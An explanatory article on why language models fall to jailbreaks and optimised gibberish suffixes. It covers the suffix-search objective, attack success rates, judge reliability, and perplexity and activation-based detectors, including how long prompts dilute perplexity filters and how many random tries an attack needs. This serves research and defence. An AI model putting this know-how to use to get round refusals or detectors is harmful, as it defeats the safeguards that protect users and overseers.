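# Out-of-distribution inputs and the vulnerability of language models to adversarial prompts

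## What is an adversarial prompt, and what does a language model do with its input?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next piece of text is. A chatbot is such a model, trained further so that its continuations read as replies to a user, and run repeatedly to produce each reply. Developers also train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. An adversarial prompt is an input chosen to make a model behave in a way its developers tried to prevent. The most familiar kind is the jailbreak, which gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

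Many jailbreaks are recognisable as persuasion or trickery, such as wrapping the request in a story or claiming a professional need for the answer. Others add a run of gibberish to the end of a plainly worded request. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, describe these additions as "short, nonsensical suffixes". It is perhaps not surprising that trickery sometimes works on a system trained on human writing, but it is odd that gibberish does too. Understanding how odd requires some idea of what a model does with the text it receives.

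### From text to probabilities

A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes briefly. The procedure starts from single bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters, and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text into a new token. Common words tend to end up as one token and rare words as several. The single bytes stay in the vocabulary, which guarantees, as *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (2026) explains, that every string can be split into tokens in at least one way. The tokeniser can therefore process even a line of random punctuation.

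Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a learned table. In a small open model that features in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), the list is 2,048 numbers long and passes through 16 layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two parts of a layer. Attention moves information between positions: for each token, it computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, and adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the token's own. The feed-forward unit works on one position at a time. On a common reading, it compares the vector with a large stock of learned patterns and adds a further learned vector for each pattern, scaled by how well that pattern matches. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*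 (2026) puts a layer into one line:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what attention and the feed-forward unit add. Activations are the vectors that a model computes internally for each token, and much of the research on jailbreaks consists of measuring them.

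After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more learned matrix. The result is a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with a five-token opening whose next word should be the name of Germany's capital. A good model assigns the highest probability to "Berlin", a much lower one to "Bonn" and an even lower one to "Paris".

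The software around the model then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Alternatively, the software can draw a token at random according to the probabilities. It divides the scores by a setting called temperature before the softmax, so a high temperature flattens the distribution and makes unlikely tokens more probable.

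### An answer for every string

All of this makes up a single function, the input-output mapping, which takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every possible next token. The mapping cannot reject an input the way a calculator rejects division by zero or a compiler rejects a program with a missing bracket. An exponential is always positive, so softmax gives every token some probability after any input that fits within the model's length limit. A chatbot can reply that it does not understand, but that reply is also a continuation that training has made probable in some contexts.

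Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a case of this in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. A byte-pair tokeniser always splits a given text in the same way, although its vocabulary usually allows many other splits ("dog" could be one token or three). The other splits therefore never occur in the training data, however large it is, but models still give them nonzero probability. Vieira and colleagues regard this as wasted probability and show how to remove it. It also shows that a model has no built-in way to treat an impossible sequence differently from a familiar one.

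SmolLM3, an open model whose figures appear in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{102}$ different sequences of twenty tokens. Its main pretraining run covered 8 trillion tokens, or about $10^{13}$. Training shapes the mapping only through this text, so for almost every possible sequence, the output is whatever follows from numbers fitted to other sequences. Developers often want the model to extend to new sequences in this way, since a model that could handle only sentences it had already seen would be useless.

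### Training, and what a refusal is

Training sets the learned numbers in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these token probabilities, so the adjustment makes the passage more probable too. A model that has only been pretrained continues a harmful question much as its training texts might have, sometimes with an answer.

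Safety training comes after pretraining and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning with preference-based methods, as described in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. Preference-based methods raise the probability of replies that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate more highly. Safety training is part of post-training, which uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* gives figures for the open model Olmo 3 of 5.93 trillion tokens for the first stage of pretraining and 45 billion for post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. Safety gets only part of the 45 billion, because post-training also teaches instruction-following and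 other skills.

Safety training changes the same numbers that pretraining set, and a refusal is an output of the same mapping: after a harmful request, the tokens that begin a refusal have become very probable. The training does not put a filter around the model, though companies often add one separately. Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 chatbot, on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, and in 96.1% of cases the reply began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Much of the model's behaviour depends on those first words. The base model, without safety training, gave harmful output on 68.6% of the instructions. When they started its reply with a five-word apologetic refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%, presumably because people who write such words seldom go on to help.

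Current models still show the pattern. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models, some of them from 2026, and could usually tell from the first few tokens whether a reply would be a refusal. The results also show that refusal is a matter of probability. At temperature 2.0, far above ordinary settings, random sampling preserved on average 91.9% of the refusals that greedy decoding gives. With ten samples per prompt and the wording unchanged, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

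In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, however, the first token is a poor guide to whether the model will refuse. In the models that *First Token Matters* (2026) examines, words such as "Okay" are the most likely opening even when the model goes on to decline, and the refusal comes only after the reasoning.

### Jailbreaks in ordinary language and optimised prompts

In *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) sort known attacks mainly by what the attacker can see of the model. For explaining why attacks work, it is more useful to distinguish prompts that people can read from prompts found by automatic search. Readable jailbreaks include invented scenarios and requests reworded to sound innocent. Optimised prompts come from an automatic search over tokens, often with access to the model's internals, and people often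 cannot read them. The two kinds overlap, because some searches select for readability as well as success, and some attackers use a second language model to reword requests automatically in normal prose.

Most searches for optimised prompts share one objective. Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the added tokens and $y$ for a short opening in which the model agrees to help. The search looks for the $s$ that minimises

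$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_i \mid x, s, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

and so makes the compliant opening as probable as possible. The objective leaves the rest of the answer open. A harmful request has many possible answers, and a target that fixed one of them would suit only one request, whereas an agreeing opening suits nearly all. The bet is that a model which has begun to comply will carry on, the mirror image of what Qi and colleagues saw with refusals. Nothing in the formula asks that $s$ should mean anything.

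*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the puzzle prominent. Earlier automatic searches had mostly failed against safety-trained models. The paper's search obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and the resulting suffixes also worked on commercial systems whose internals the search had not used. They succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude. All of these models are long out of date. The transfer was startling because, if a nonsense string exploited an accident in one model's parameters, there was no obvious reason to expect it to work on another model.

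Ball and colleagues later studied suffix transfer more systematically, with 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. A suffix sometimes failed on the request it was made for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which is hard to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5, which is easier to jailbreak, than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama.

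### Counting successes

Figures such as 84% are attack success rates. For $n$ harmful requests $q_i$ and the model's responses $r_i$, the rate in its simplest form is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, r_i)$$

where $J$ is a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that it is only a stand-in, often a poor one, for the standard that researchers really care about.

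Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed how poor the oldest scoring method is in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, where they ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the results in three ways. The oldest method counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. One attack, which translates the request into a language with little training text, succeeded in 96.0% of cases by that method, but in only 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answer was. With Vicuna, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed had only translated the request back into English. They also tested a suffix search like that of Zou and colleagues. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is for the request alone and the second is for the request with its suffix.

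| Target model | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model with scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0% → 34% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | 30% → 90% | 4% → 36% | 24% → 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% → 74% | 0% → 24% | 0% → 28% |

Each cell covers only 50 requests, so a single request changes the result by two percentage points, and Nguyen and colleagues were not trying to match the original attack's strength. Even so, the suffix's effect on Vicuna is 60 percentage points by one count and 10 by the other.

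Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. More tries also make it more likely that a judge will wrongly mark at least one response as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, many of them from attacks that sample repeatedly, and human labellers found only 1,437 of them harmful. Four widely used judges, tested against the human labels, did little better than chance on average.

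Other checks of judges have had more favourable results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best judge agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, although the work that proposed that judge also supplied the first set. Ball and colleagues checked their own judge against people and found 98.65% agreement. It is probably sensible to distrust any single success rate, especially an old one based on refusal phrases, and to give more weight to differences that remain under a strict judge.

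By the scoring guide, Llama 2 and Qwen3 answered none of the bare requests, but with a suffix they answered 18% and 28% of them, respectively. The harmful request was still in plain words, and the extra tokens gave no reason to grant it. This raises the question of why adding nonsense changes whether a model refuses.

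## What counts as out of distribution for a language model?

One answer is that the nonsense is out of distribution (OOD), meaning it is so unlike the model's training data that training did not determine what should follow it. The forum writer eggsyntax has questioned what OOD could mean for a language model. As a test, eggsyntax defined a "fnurzle" as an object that is pink, round, noisy, corrugated, sparkly and made of glass, and asked a chatbot what would happen to one dropped in a living room. The chatbot replied that it would probably shatter, perhaps noisily, and that the pieces might scatter. This was a sensible answer to a question that almost certainly nobody had written before.

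A string can't count as out of distribution just because it is missing from the training data, since most text is new in this way. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, indexed the Pile, a public pretraining collection of 334 billion tokens, and looked up text that people had written after its cutoff date. The Pile lacked about 5% of the text's pairs of neighbouring tokens, 98% of its ten-token sequences and, to the nearest percent, all of its hundred-token sequences.

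The term is easier to apply to image classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane. Any label it gives is wrong, because "airplane" is not among its possible outputs. A language model's possible outputs always include a suitable reply to any prompt, even if that reply is a refusal, so a missing output cannot explain why the model replies badly to a strange prompt.

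Researchers have used "OOD" for at least five properties of a prompt, and each needs its own kind of measurement.

| The prompt... | Typical measure | What the measurement requires |
|---|---|---|
| contains rarely trained tokens | how often each token occurs in training | the training data |
| is an improbable sequence of tokens | perplexity | a language model or a table of counts |
| is familiar from pretraining but absent from safety training | ratio of the text's probabilities before and after the later training | both versions of the model |
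| produces unusual activations | distance from the activations of reference texts | the model's internals and a reference set |
| combines familiar features in unfamiliar ways | divergence between training and test combinations | a list of features and combinations |

### Rare tokens and improbable sequences

A token can be in the vocabulary but hardly occur in the training data, so training has had little chance to adjust its vector. If the data is public, we can find such tokens by counting. There are not many of them. Merrill and colleagues expect nearly every individual token in a new text to have occurred in training because of how tokenisers work. The exceptions include the "glitch tokens" that trigger odd behaviour in some models. But a string of very common tokens can also be gibberish, so a measure must account for token order to detect it.

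Perplexity does this. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, use a version simple enough to work by hand. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. The probability of a token $w_n$ after $w_{n-1}$ is the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the number of times $w_{n-1}$ occurs. They add one to every pair's count, since a pair with zero probability would make the perplexity infinite. For a run of $W$ tokens, the perplexity is

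$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{W} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{\frac{1}{W-1}}$$

Four tokens make three pairs. If the pairs have probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, the inverses multiply to a million, and the cube root of a million is 100. Each token was roughly as hard to predict as a choice among a hundred equally likely ones. Three pairs with a probability of 1/100,000 each give an average of 100,000. Two pairs of 1/10 and one of 1/10,000,000 give only 1,000, the same as three pairs of 1/1,000, even though one of the pairs is a hundred times less likely than any in the 100,000 example.

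Boreiko and colleagues set their perplexity limit at 38,276 so that 99.9% of natural text passes. They apply it to every window of eight tokens, so a long ordinary passage cannot dilute a strange one. The run with a perplexity of 100,000 fails, but the run with one bizarre pair among ordinary ones passes easily.

Averaging over a whole prompt can hide even a very unusual suffix. The forum post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* scored attacks with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found that the results closely matched a simple average over a request of about 14.5 tokens with a perplexity of 10 and a 28-token suffix with a perplexity of 25,000. The combined perplexity is about 1,700. If the request were a thousand tokens long, the same suffix would raise the perplexity of the whole prompt to only about 12. The post proposes looking at each token's surprisal,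 $-\log p$, separately.

Some strange prompts also don't have high perplexity. Another of eggsyntax's candidates for an OOD prompt was the word "transom" repeated 1,700 times. A language model soon predicts each repetition with confidence, so the prompt's perplexity should be low. In the GPT-2 scores, harmful requests followed by twenty exclamation marks scored only about 10 to 20. Jailbreaks written by people mostly scored between 20 and 60, well within the range of ordinary reading-comprehension prompts.

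Inputs can have low perplexity and still be out of distribution. Suppose the training data follows a bell curve centred on zero and a model has learned that curve exactly. A set of points bunched tightly around zero comes from a different distribution, yet the model assigns these points a higher average probability than the training data itself.

### Familiar to one training stage and strange to another

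A perplexity computed from web text and books measures how unusual a prompt is relative to something like the pretraining data. A prompt could be ordinary by that measure and still resemble nothing in the safety training data. Some researchers explain jailbreaks by this gap, which they call mismatched generalisation.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, offer a way to measure gaps of this kind:

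$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

The ratio is high for text that was more probable before fine-tuning than after it. They tested it on Llama 2, with posts from old internet newsgroups as the fine-tuning data and sentences from film reviews as the OOD text. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen OOD text is rated as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ratio reached 1.000. The text's probability alone reached 0.008, which means that it almost always rated the familiar text as more unusual. This is probably because longer texts generally have lower probabilities, and newsgroup posts are much longer than review sentences.

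For example, they asked MetaMath-7B, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. It calculated that 30 states out of 50 is 60% and gave 30 as its final answer. The question would not be unusual in pretraining, but it was unlike the fine-tuning data, and the model treated it as an arithmetic problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio on topics, spam and question answering, but not on safety training. The ratio might not carry over directly, because safety training mainly changes the probability of replies and doesn't necessarily change the probability of prompts much. They found the ratio uninformative for short questions alone, so they scored each question together with the model's answer.

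### Distance between activations

Researchers can also compare the activations that a prompt produces with those of texts they already regard as normal. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Imagine the activations of the normal texts as a cloud of points, long in some directions and thin in others. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the centre of the cloud in units of the cloud's own spread. Ten steps in a direction where the standard deviation is 10 count as one unit, and ten steps in a direction where it is 1 count as ten. With $\mu$ for the centre and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records the cloud's spread and tilt, the formula is

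$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Like perplexity, Mahalanobis distance gives a single number for how unusual something is against a reference, but it is computed from activations. The two measures can give different results. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC news and then gave it other texts, including articles from other news publishers ("near" OOD) and casual dialogues ("far" OOD). The perplexity of the model's summaries distinguished CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.424, while the Mahalanobis distance of the same summaries' activations reached 0.944.

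The distance assumes that activations form a single cloud, but *Rainproof* (2022) shows that those of text-generating models can form several clusters, so the centre may lie where hardly any text does. The distance can also fail when a model lacks features that its training never needed. Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never learned what separates dogs from cats, so the dogs' activations overlapped with the cats', and the distance scored 0.537, barely better than guessing. One of the measures in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) instead counts the internal features that a prompt activates and no trusted example activated.

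Whether a prompt counts as out of distribution depends heavily on the reference texts. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, used 200 ordinary instructions as their reference. They measured how far a prompt's changes in activations from each layer to the next departed from the usual pattern, and set the threshold to flag about 10% of ordinary prompts. The method flagged 92–100% of jailbreaks built on one well-known kind of role-play template and 65.5–99% of prompts with optimised suffixes. It also flagged harmful requests with no jailbreak, from 27% on Llama-3-8B to 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. Safety-trained models normally refuse such requests, so a high score on this measure does not mean safety training will fail.

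*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a prompt is from a safety filter's own training examples, both safe and unsafe. A prompt counts as OOD only if it is far from both groups. A plainly harmful request would presumably not count, because it would resemble the unsafe examples. The same prompt can therefore be OOD or not, depending on which texts a researcher compares it with.

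### Familiar parts in new combinations

The fnurzle is new mostly because it combines the common words "pink", "glass", "noisy" and "corrugated" in an unfamiliar way. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) presents a measure of this kind of novelty. In its simplest example, a system learns from "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and is then asked who produced Inception and whether Nolan directed Goldfinger. The parts, called atoms, are the same in training and test, but the combinations, called compounds, are new.

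For an atom or compound $k$ with frequency $p_k$ in training and $q_k$ in the test, they define the divergence as

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

Divergence is 0 if the frequencies match exactly and 1 if the two sets share nothing. The parameter $\alpha$ is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes it matter more whether a compound occurred in training at all than how often. The hardest tests kept atom divergence to about 0.02 and raised compound divergence to about 0.7. The accuracy of three kinds of network fell as compound divergence rose.

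Accuracy does not always fall as compound divergence rises. In the experiments of *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), it rose with divergence, with mean correlations between 0.89 and 0.96 in three groups of datasets. More divergence there could mean that the training set covered a wider range of cases. The paper concludes that compound divergence is too vague to serve as a general measure. It would be even harder to apply to chatbots, because nobody has a complete list of the parts that make up ordinary prompts. Keysers and colleagues had such a list for their questions because they generated them from explicit rules.

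### Kinds and degrees of strangeness

Even a prompt that is OOD by an agreed measure could affect a model in several ways. Maxime Riché proposes five regimes in *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, and the title is a fair description of their status:

- *No extractable information.* The model finds nothing it can use and drifts towards its baseline behaviour. Riché cites a supporting publication only for this regime.
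- *Extreme information.* Features take values beyond the range in training, and the model may behave as it would at the edge of that range.
- *Inner OOD.* Each feature value is familiar but the mixture is new, and the model may blend the nearest familiar behaviours.
- *Far or disrupting OOD.* The input breaks the rules of thumb that worked in the other regimes. Adversarial search can find such inputs.
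- *Fine-tuning or jailbreaking OOD.* The input lies outside the fine-tuning data but inside the pretraining data, and the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.

Inner OOD is close to what Keysers and colleagues measure, and the jailbreaking regime is the gap between training stages. The definition of the far regime includes the model's failure, so the regime cannot explain why the model's rules of thumb failed until someone supplies an independent measure of "far".

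*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) argues that detectors should distinguish OOD prompts by type and severity, because an attack may need reporting, while junk text may need only an error message. That seems sensible, but the paper's OOD category is very broad. It covers toxic requests, attacks, junk text and questions the model cannot answer, such as one about the current weather in Berlin. The Berlin question is ordinary text, and the model cannot answer it because it lacks a weather report. If harmful requests are OOD by definition, then every jailbreak is OOD too, and the term no longer helps explain why a model refuses one harmful request and answers another.

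### Naming the stage and the measure

Researchers often complain about the term "out of distribution" (OOD). Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, call its use ambiguous and distinguish four types of OOD data. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) asks researchers to agree on a finer definition for language, and notes that the training data of most large models is unavailable. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) observes that even with access, the size of the data makes it hard to tell what it left out. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies studies by where the data changes, such as between pretraining and fine-tuning or between fine-tuning and testing. It adds the label "assumed shift" for the many studies that never checked whether their test data differed from the training data.

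Defining OOD inputs as the ones a model gets wrong would make the explanation circular, which is a worse problem than vagueness. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) distinguish inputs that resemble an image classifier's training data from inputs it classifies correctly, and the two sets only partly overlap. When they brightened test pictures in steps, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the pictures became OOD. The classifier still got some of the brightest pictures right and some unaltered ones wrong.

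They mention that one way to draw a sharp line is to call a set of images OOD if accuracy on it drops below a chosen threshold. For safety monitors, they recommend going further and targeting the errors directly, which is reasonable because a monitor is meant to catch errors. But if "OOD" means "where the model fails", then saying that a model fails because a prompt is OOD explains nothing.

The explanation can be tested only if someone chooses the training stage, the measure and the threshold without looking at how the model responds. The fnurzle question was a new combination that caused no trouble, and many readable jailbreaks work at ordinary perplexity, so neither a new combination nor unusual perplexity alone determines whether a model fails. One version of the claim is that optimised suffixes work because their token pairs are very rare in pretraining text. Random strings with equally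 rare pairs would be a good test of this. If the model still refuses when these strings are added, rarity alone does not explain why the suffixes work.

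## Why would unfamiliar inputs expose weaknesses in how inputs are mapped to outputs?

If strange prompts make a model fail because they are strange, there must be some reason why a model would handle such prompts badly. The usual reason is an argument about what training does and does not settle:

1. The input-output mapping gives an output for every string of tokens, including strings that nobody would write.
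2. Training constrains the mapping only where there is data.
3. Everywhere else, the outputs follow from the model's architecture and from chance features of its training.
4. An attacker can search among those unconstrained strings for one whose output suits the attacker.
5. Failures should therefore gather among strings unlike the training data.

The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains these weaknesses in terms of the training algorithm, which fits a function from expected inputs to expected outputs. Training works because networks are differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in any number would alter the output. The post argues that this same property leaves networks open to attack.

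The first step follows from how softmax works, but the other steps need evidence. Training might constrain a model's outputs even on inputs far from its training data, and the outputs that training leaves unconstrained might be harmless or too hard to find.

### What the training data leaves open

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that learning to predict the next token in ordinary text doesn't guarantee how a language model will behave on gibberish. They call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data can fail to determine which of several different models is the right one. Language models are less rigid than straight lines, which two points determine completely.

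Their example is an artificial language whose strings are a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. It has two rules:

- R1: the numbers of a's and b's match.
- R2: an a never follows a b.

The prompt abaa breaks R2, and no continuation can repair that. R1 can still be satisfied, because adding bb gives three of each letter. Two models could behave identically on every prompt that the language allows, yet one could complete abaa by adding bb and stopping, while the other adds a single b and stops.

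Both can have a perfect loss. The amount by which a model $q$ falls short of the best possible loss on data from a distribution $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Any string that begins with abaa has $p(x)=0$, so it adds nothing to the sum, whatever the model does with it. The data does not define a correct continuation, since its probability would be zero divided by zero. More data from the same language would therefore never distinguish the two models.

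Reizinger and colleagues then trained small transformers on this language, using strings of up to 256 symbols. They tested the models on every eight-letter prompt, only five of which can begin or form a valid string. They gave some models only ordinary training and also trained others on rule-breaking prompts, with continuations that either always balanced the letters or never did.

| Training | Loss on valid strings | R1 satisfied after rule-breaking prompts |
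|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra practice with unbalanced continuations | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Extra practice with balanced continuations | 0.0199 | 83% |

The extra training deliberately made the models differ, so ordinary training would not produce the gap between 0% and 83% by accident. The gap still shows that someone who saw only the loss could not tell which of these models they had.

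Real language has no clean line between possible and impossible strings, since almost anything could turn up on a web page. Reizinger and colleagues therefore give a second version for prompts whose probability is tiny but not zero. Take a set of prompts $S$ with total probability $P(S)$, and a model that matches the true distribution everywhere except just after those prompts. There, it moves the two most probable answers to roughly their average, so that the second narrowly overtakes the first. The answer that used to lead keeps at least about half its probability, so $\log(p/q)$ is at most about $\log 2$, and

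$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \lesssim P(S)\,\log 2$$

If the prompts make up a trillionth of all text, changing the model's top answer to every one of them raises the loss by less than $10^{-12}$. The prompts in their proof are long lists of worked examples, which become exponentially less probable as the list grows. A model can therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still be unable to learn a task from examples in its prompt.

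Actual language models, however, are good at picking up tasks from examples. Reizinger and colleagues mainly ask why models do so much better on unusual prompts than the loss requires, and they credit inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. So the result supports the claim that data does not fully determine behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect bad behaviour.

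### Architecture and chance

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several architectures on the same language. A transformer, an LSTM (an older recurrent network) and Mamba (a newer design) all followed both rules perfectly on valid prompts, with losses between 0.019 and 0.022. After rule-breaking prompts, the transformer satisfied R1 66% of the time, the LSTM 38% and Mamba 30%, compared with 15% for random output. These are averages over only five training runs, and the LSTM's runs had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

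All three networks behaved consistently, always keeping a's before b's in the part they added, even though the prompt had already broken that rule. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that training favours the simplest rules that fit the data. Their transformer first learned to put a's before b's and only later to match the number of a's and b's.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a common kind of simple feedforward network, if large enough, approaches a straight-line function along any direction away from the origin. Far from the training data, its outputs therefore follow a nearly straight line even if the true function curves. The proof doesn't apply to transformers, but it clearly shows that a network's architecture can determine its outputs on inputs the training data doesn't cover.

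Chance also affects the results. Reizinger and colleagues' 43.7% is an average over 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. Individual runs ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, looked for the same effect in jailbreaks. They started with billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 collections of text, using three random seeds for each collection. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. They sampled 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model didn't refuse. The table shows the average correlation between two models' non-refusal rates across the prompts, corrected for sampling noise.

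| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

Changing the run made far more difference than changing the data. Even repeating one run from its original seed raised the correlation to only 0.844, apparently because small irregularities in GPU arithmetic changed the course of training. The attack template that worked best on one model remained the best in only 27% of cases after a new pretraining run, compared with 67% after a repeat of the safety training. The data had more influence on how often models failed overall, accounting for about half of the variance.

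This is good evidence that chance partly determines which jailbreaks work. But a correlation of 0.811 is high, so models from separate training runs shared most of the pattern. Most of the prompts were readable jailbreaks, and Chang and colleagues did not measure how unusual each one was. Chance alone also does not easily explain why optimised suffixes transfer between models from different companies.

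### How many strings there are, and what search adds

Even a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, smaller than SmolLM3's, allows about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty tokens. If ordinary text has a perplexity of about 20, there are effectively $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, ordinary strings of that length, so only about one possible string in $10^{68}$ is ordinary text.

Given these numbers, the claim that failures should gather among strange strings could be about either the number of failures or their rate. Almost all strings are gibberish, so almost all failures would be too, even if gibberish caused failures no more often than ordinary text does. The explanation is therefore informative only if the failure rate is higher among strange strings than among ordinary ones. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns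 that are rarer in the training data, but a search that ignores readability would probably end up with strings like these even if the rates were equal. An attacker might not need strange strings at all, because if one in a million ordinary strings caused a failure, there would be $10^{20}$ ordinary strings that did.

Suppose one suffix in a million makes a model answer a certain request. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a thousand independent random tries have about a 0.1% chance of including one that works, a million about 63%, and three million about 95%. A program can easily make a million tries, though that would be a lot for a person. If only one suffix in a trillion worked, the attacker would need a million times as many tries for the same odds, so random guessing would be a poor strategy.

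Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that methods that searched for inputs producing a rare output estimated its probability better than random sampling did. One of these methods adapted the suffix search of Zou and colleagues. The study used small transformers and eight kinds of random string, such as jumbled code or jumbled English words. Wu and Hilton chose next tokens that a model ranked first after between one in 100,000 and one in a billion such strings, rates they measured by running each model on about four billion strings. Each method then had 65,536 runs of the model to estimate the rate. For a one-in-a-billion output, that many random strings have only about one chance in 15,000 of including a single example. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies the same range of rates,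 also treats plain random sampling as infeasible in that range.

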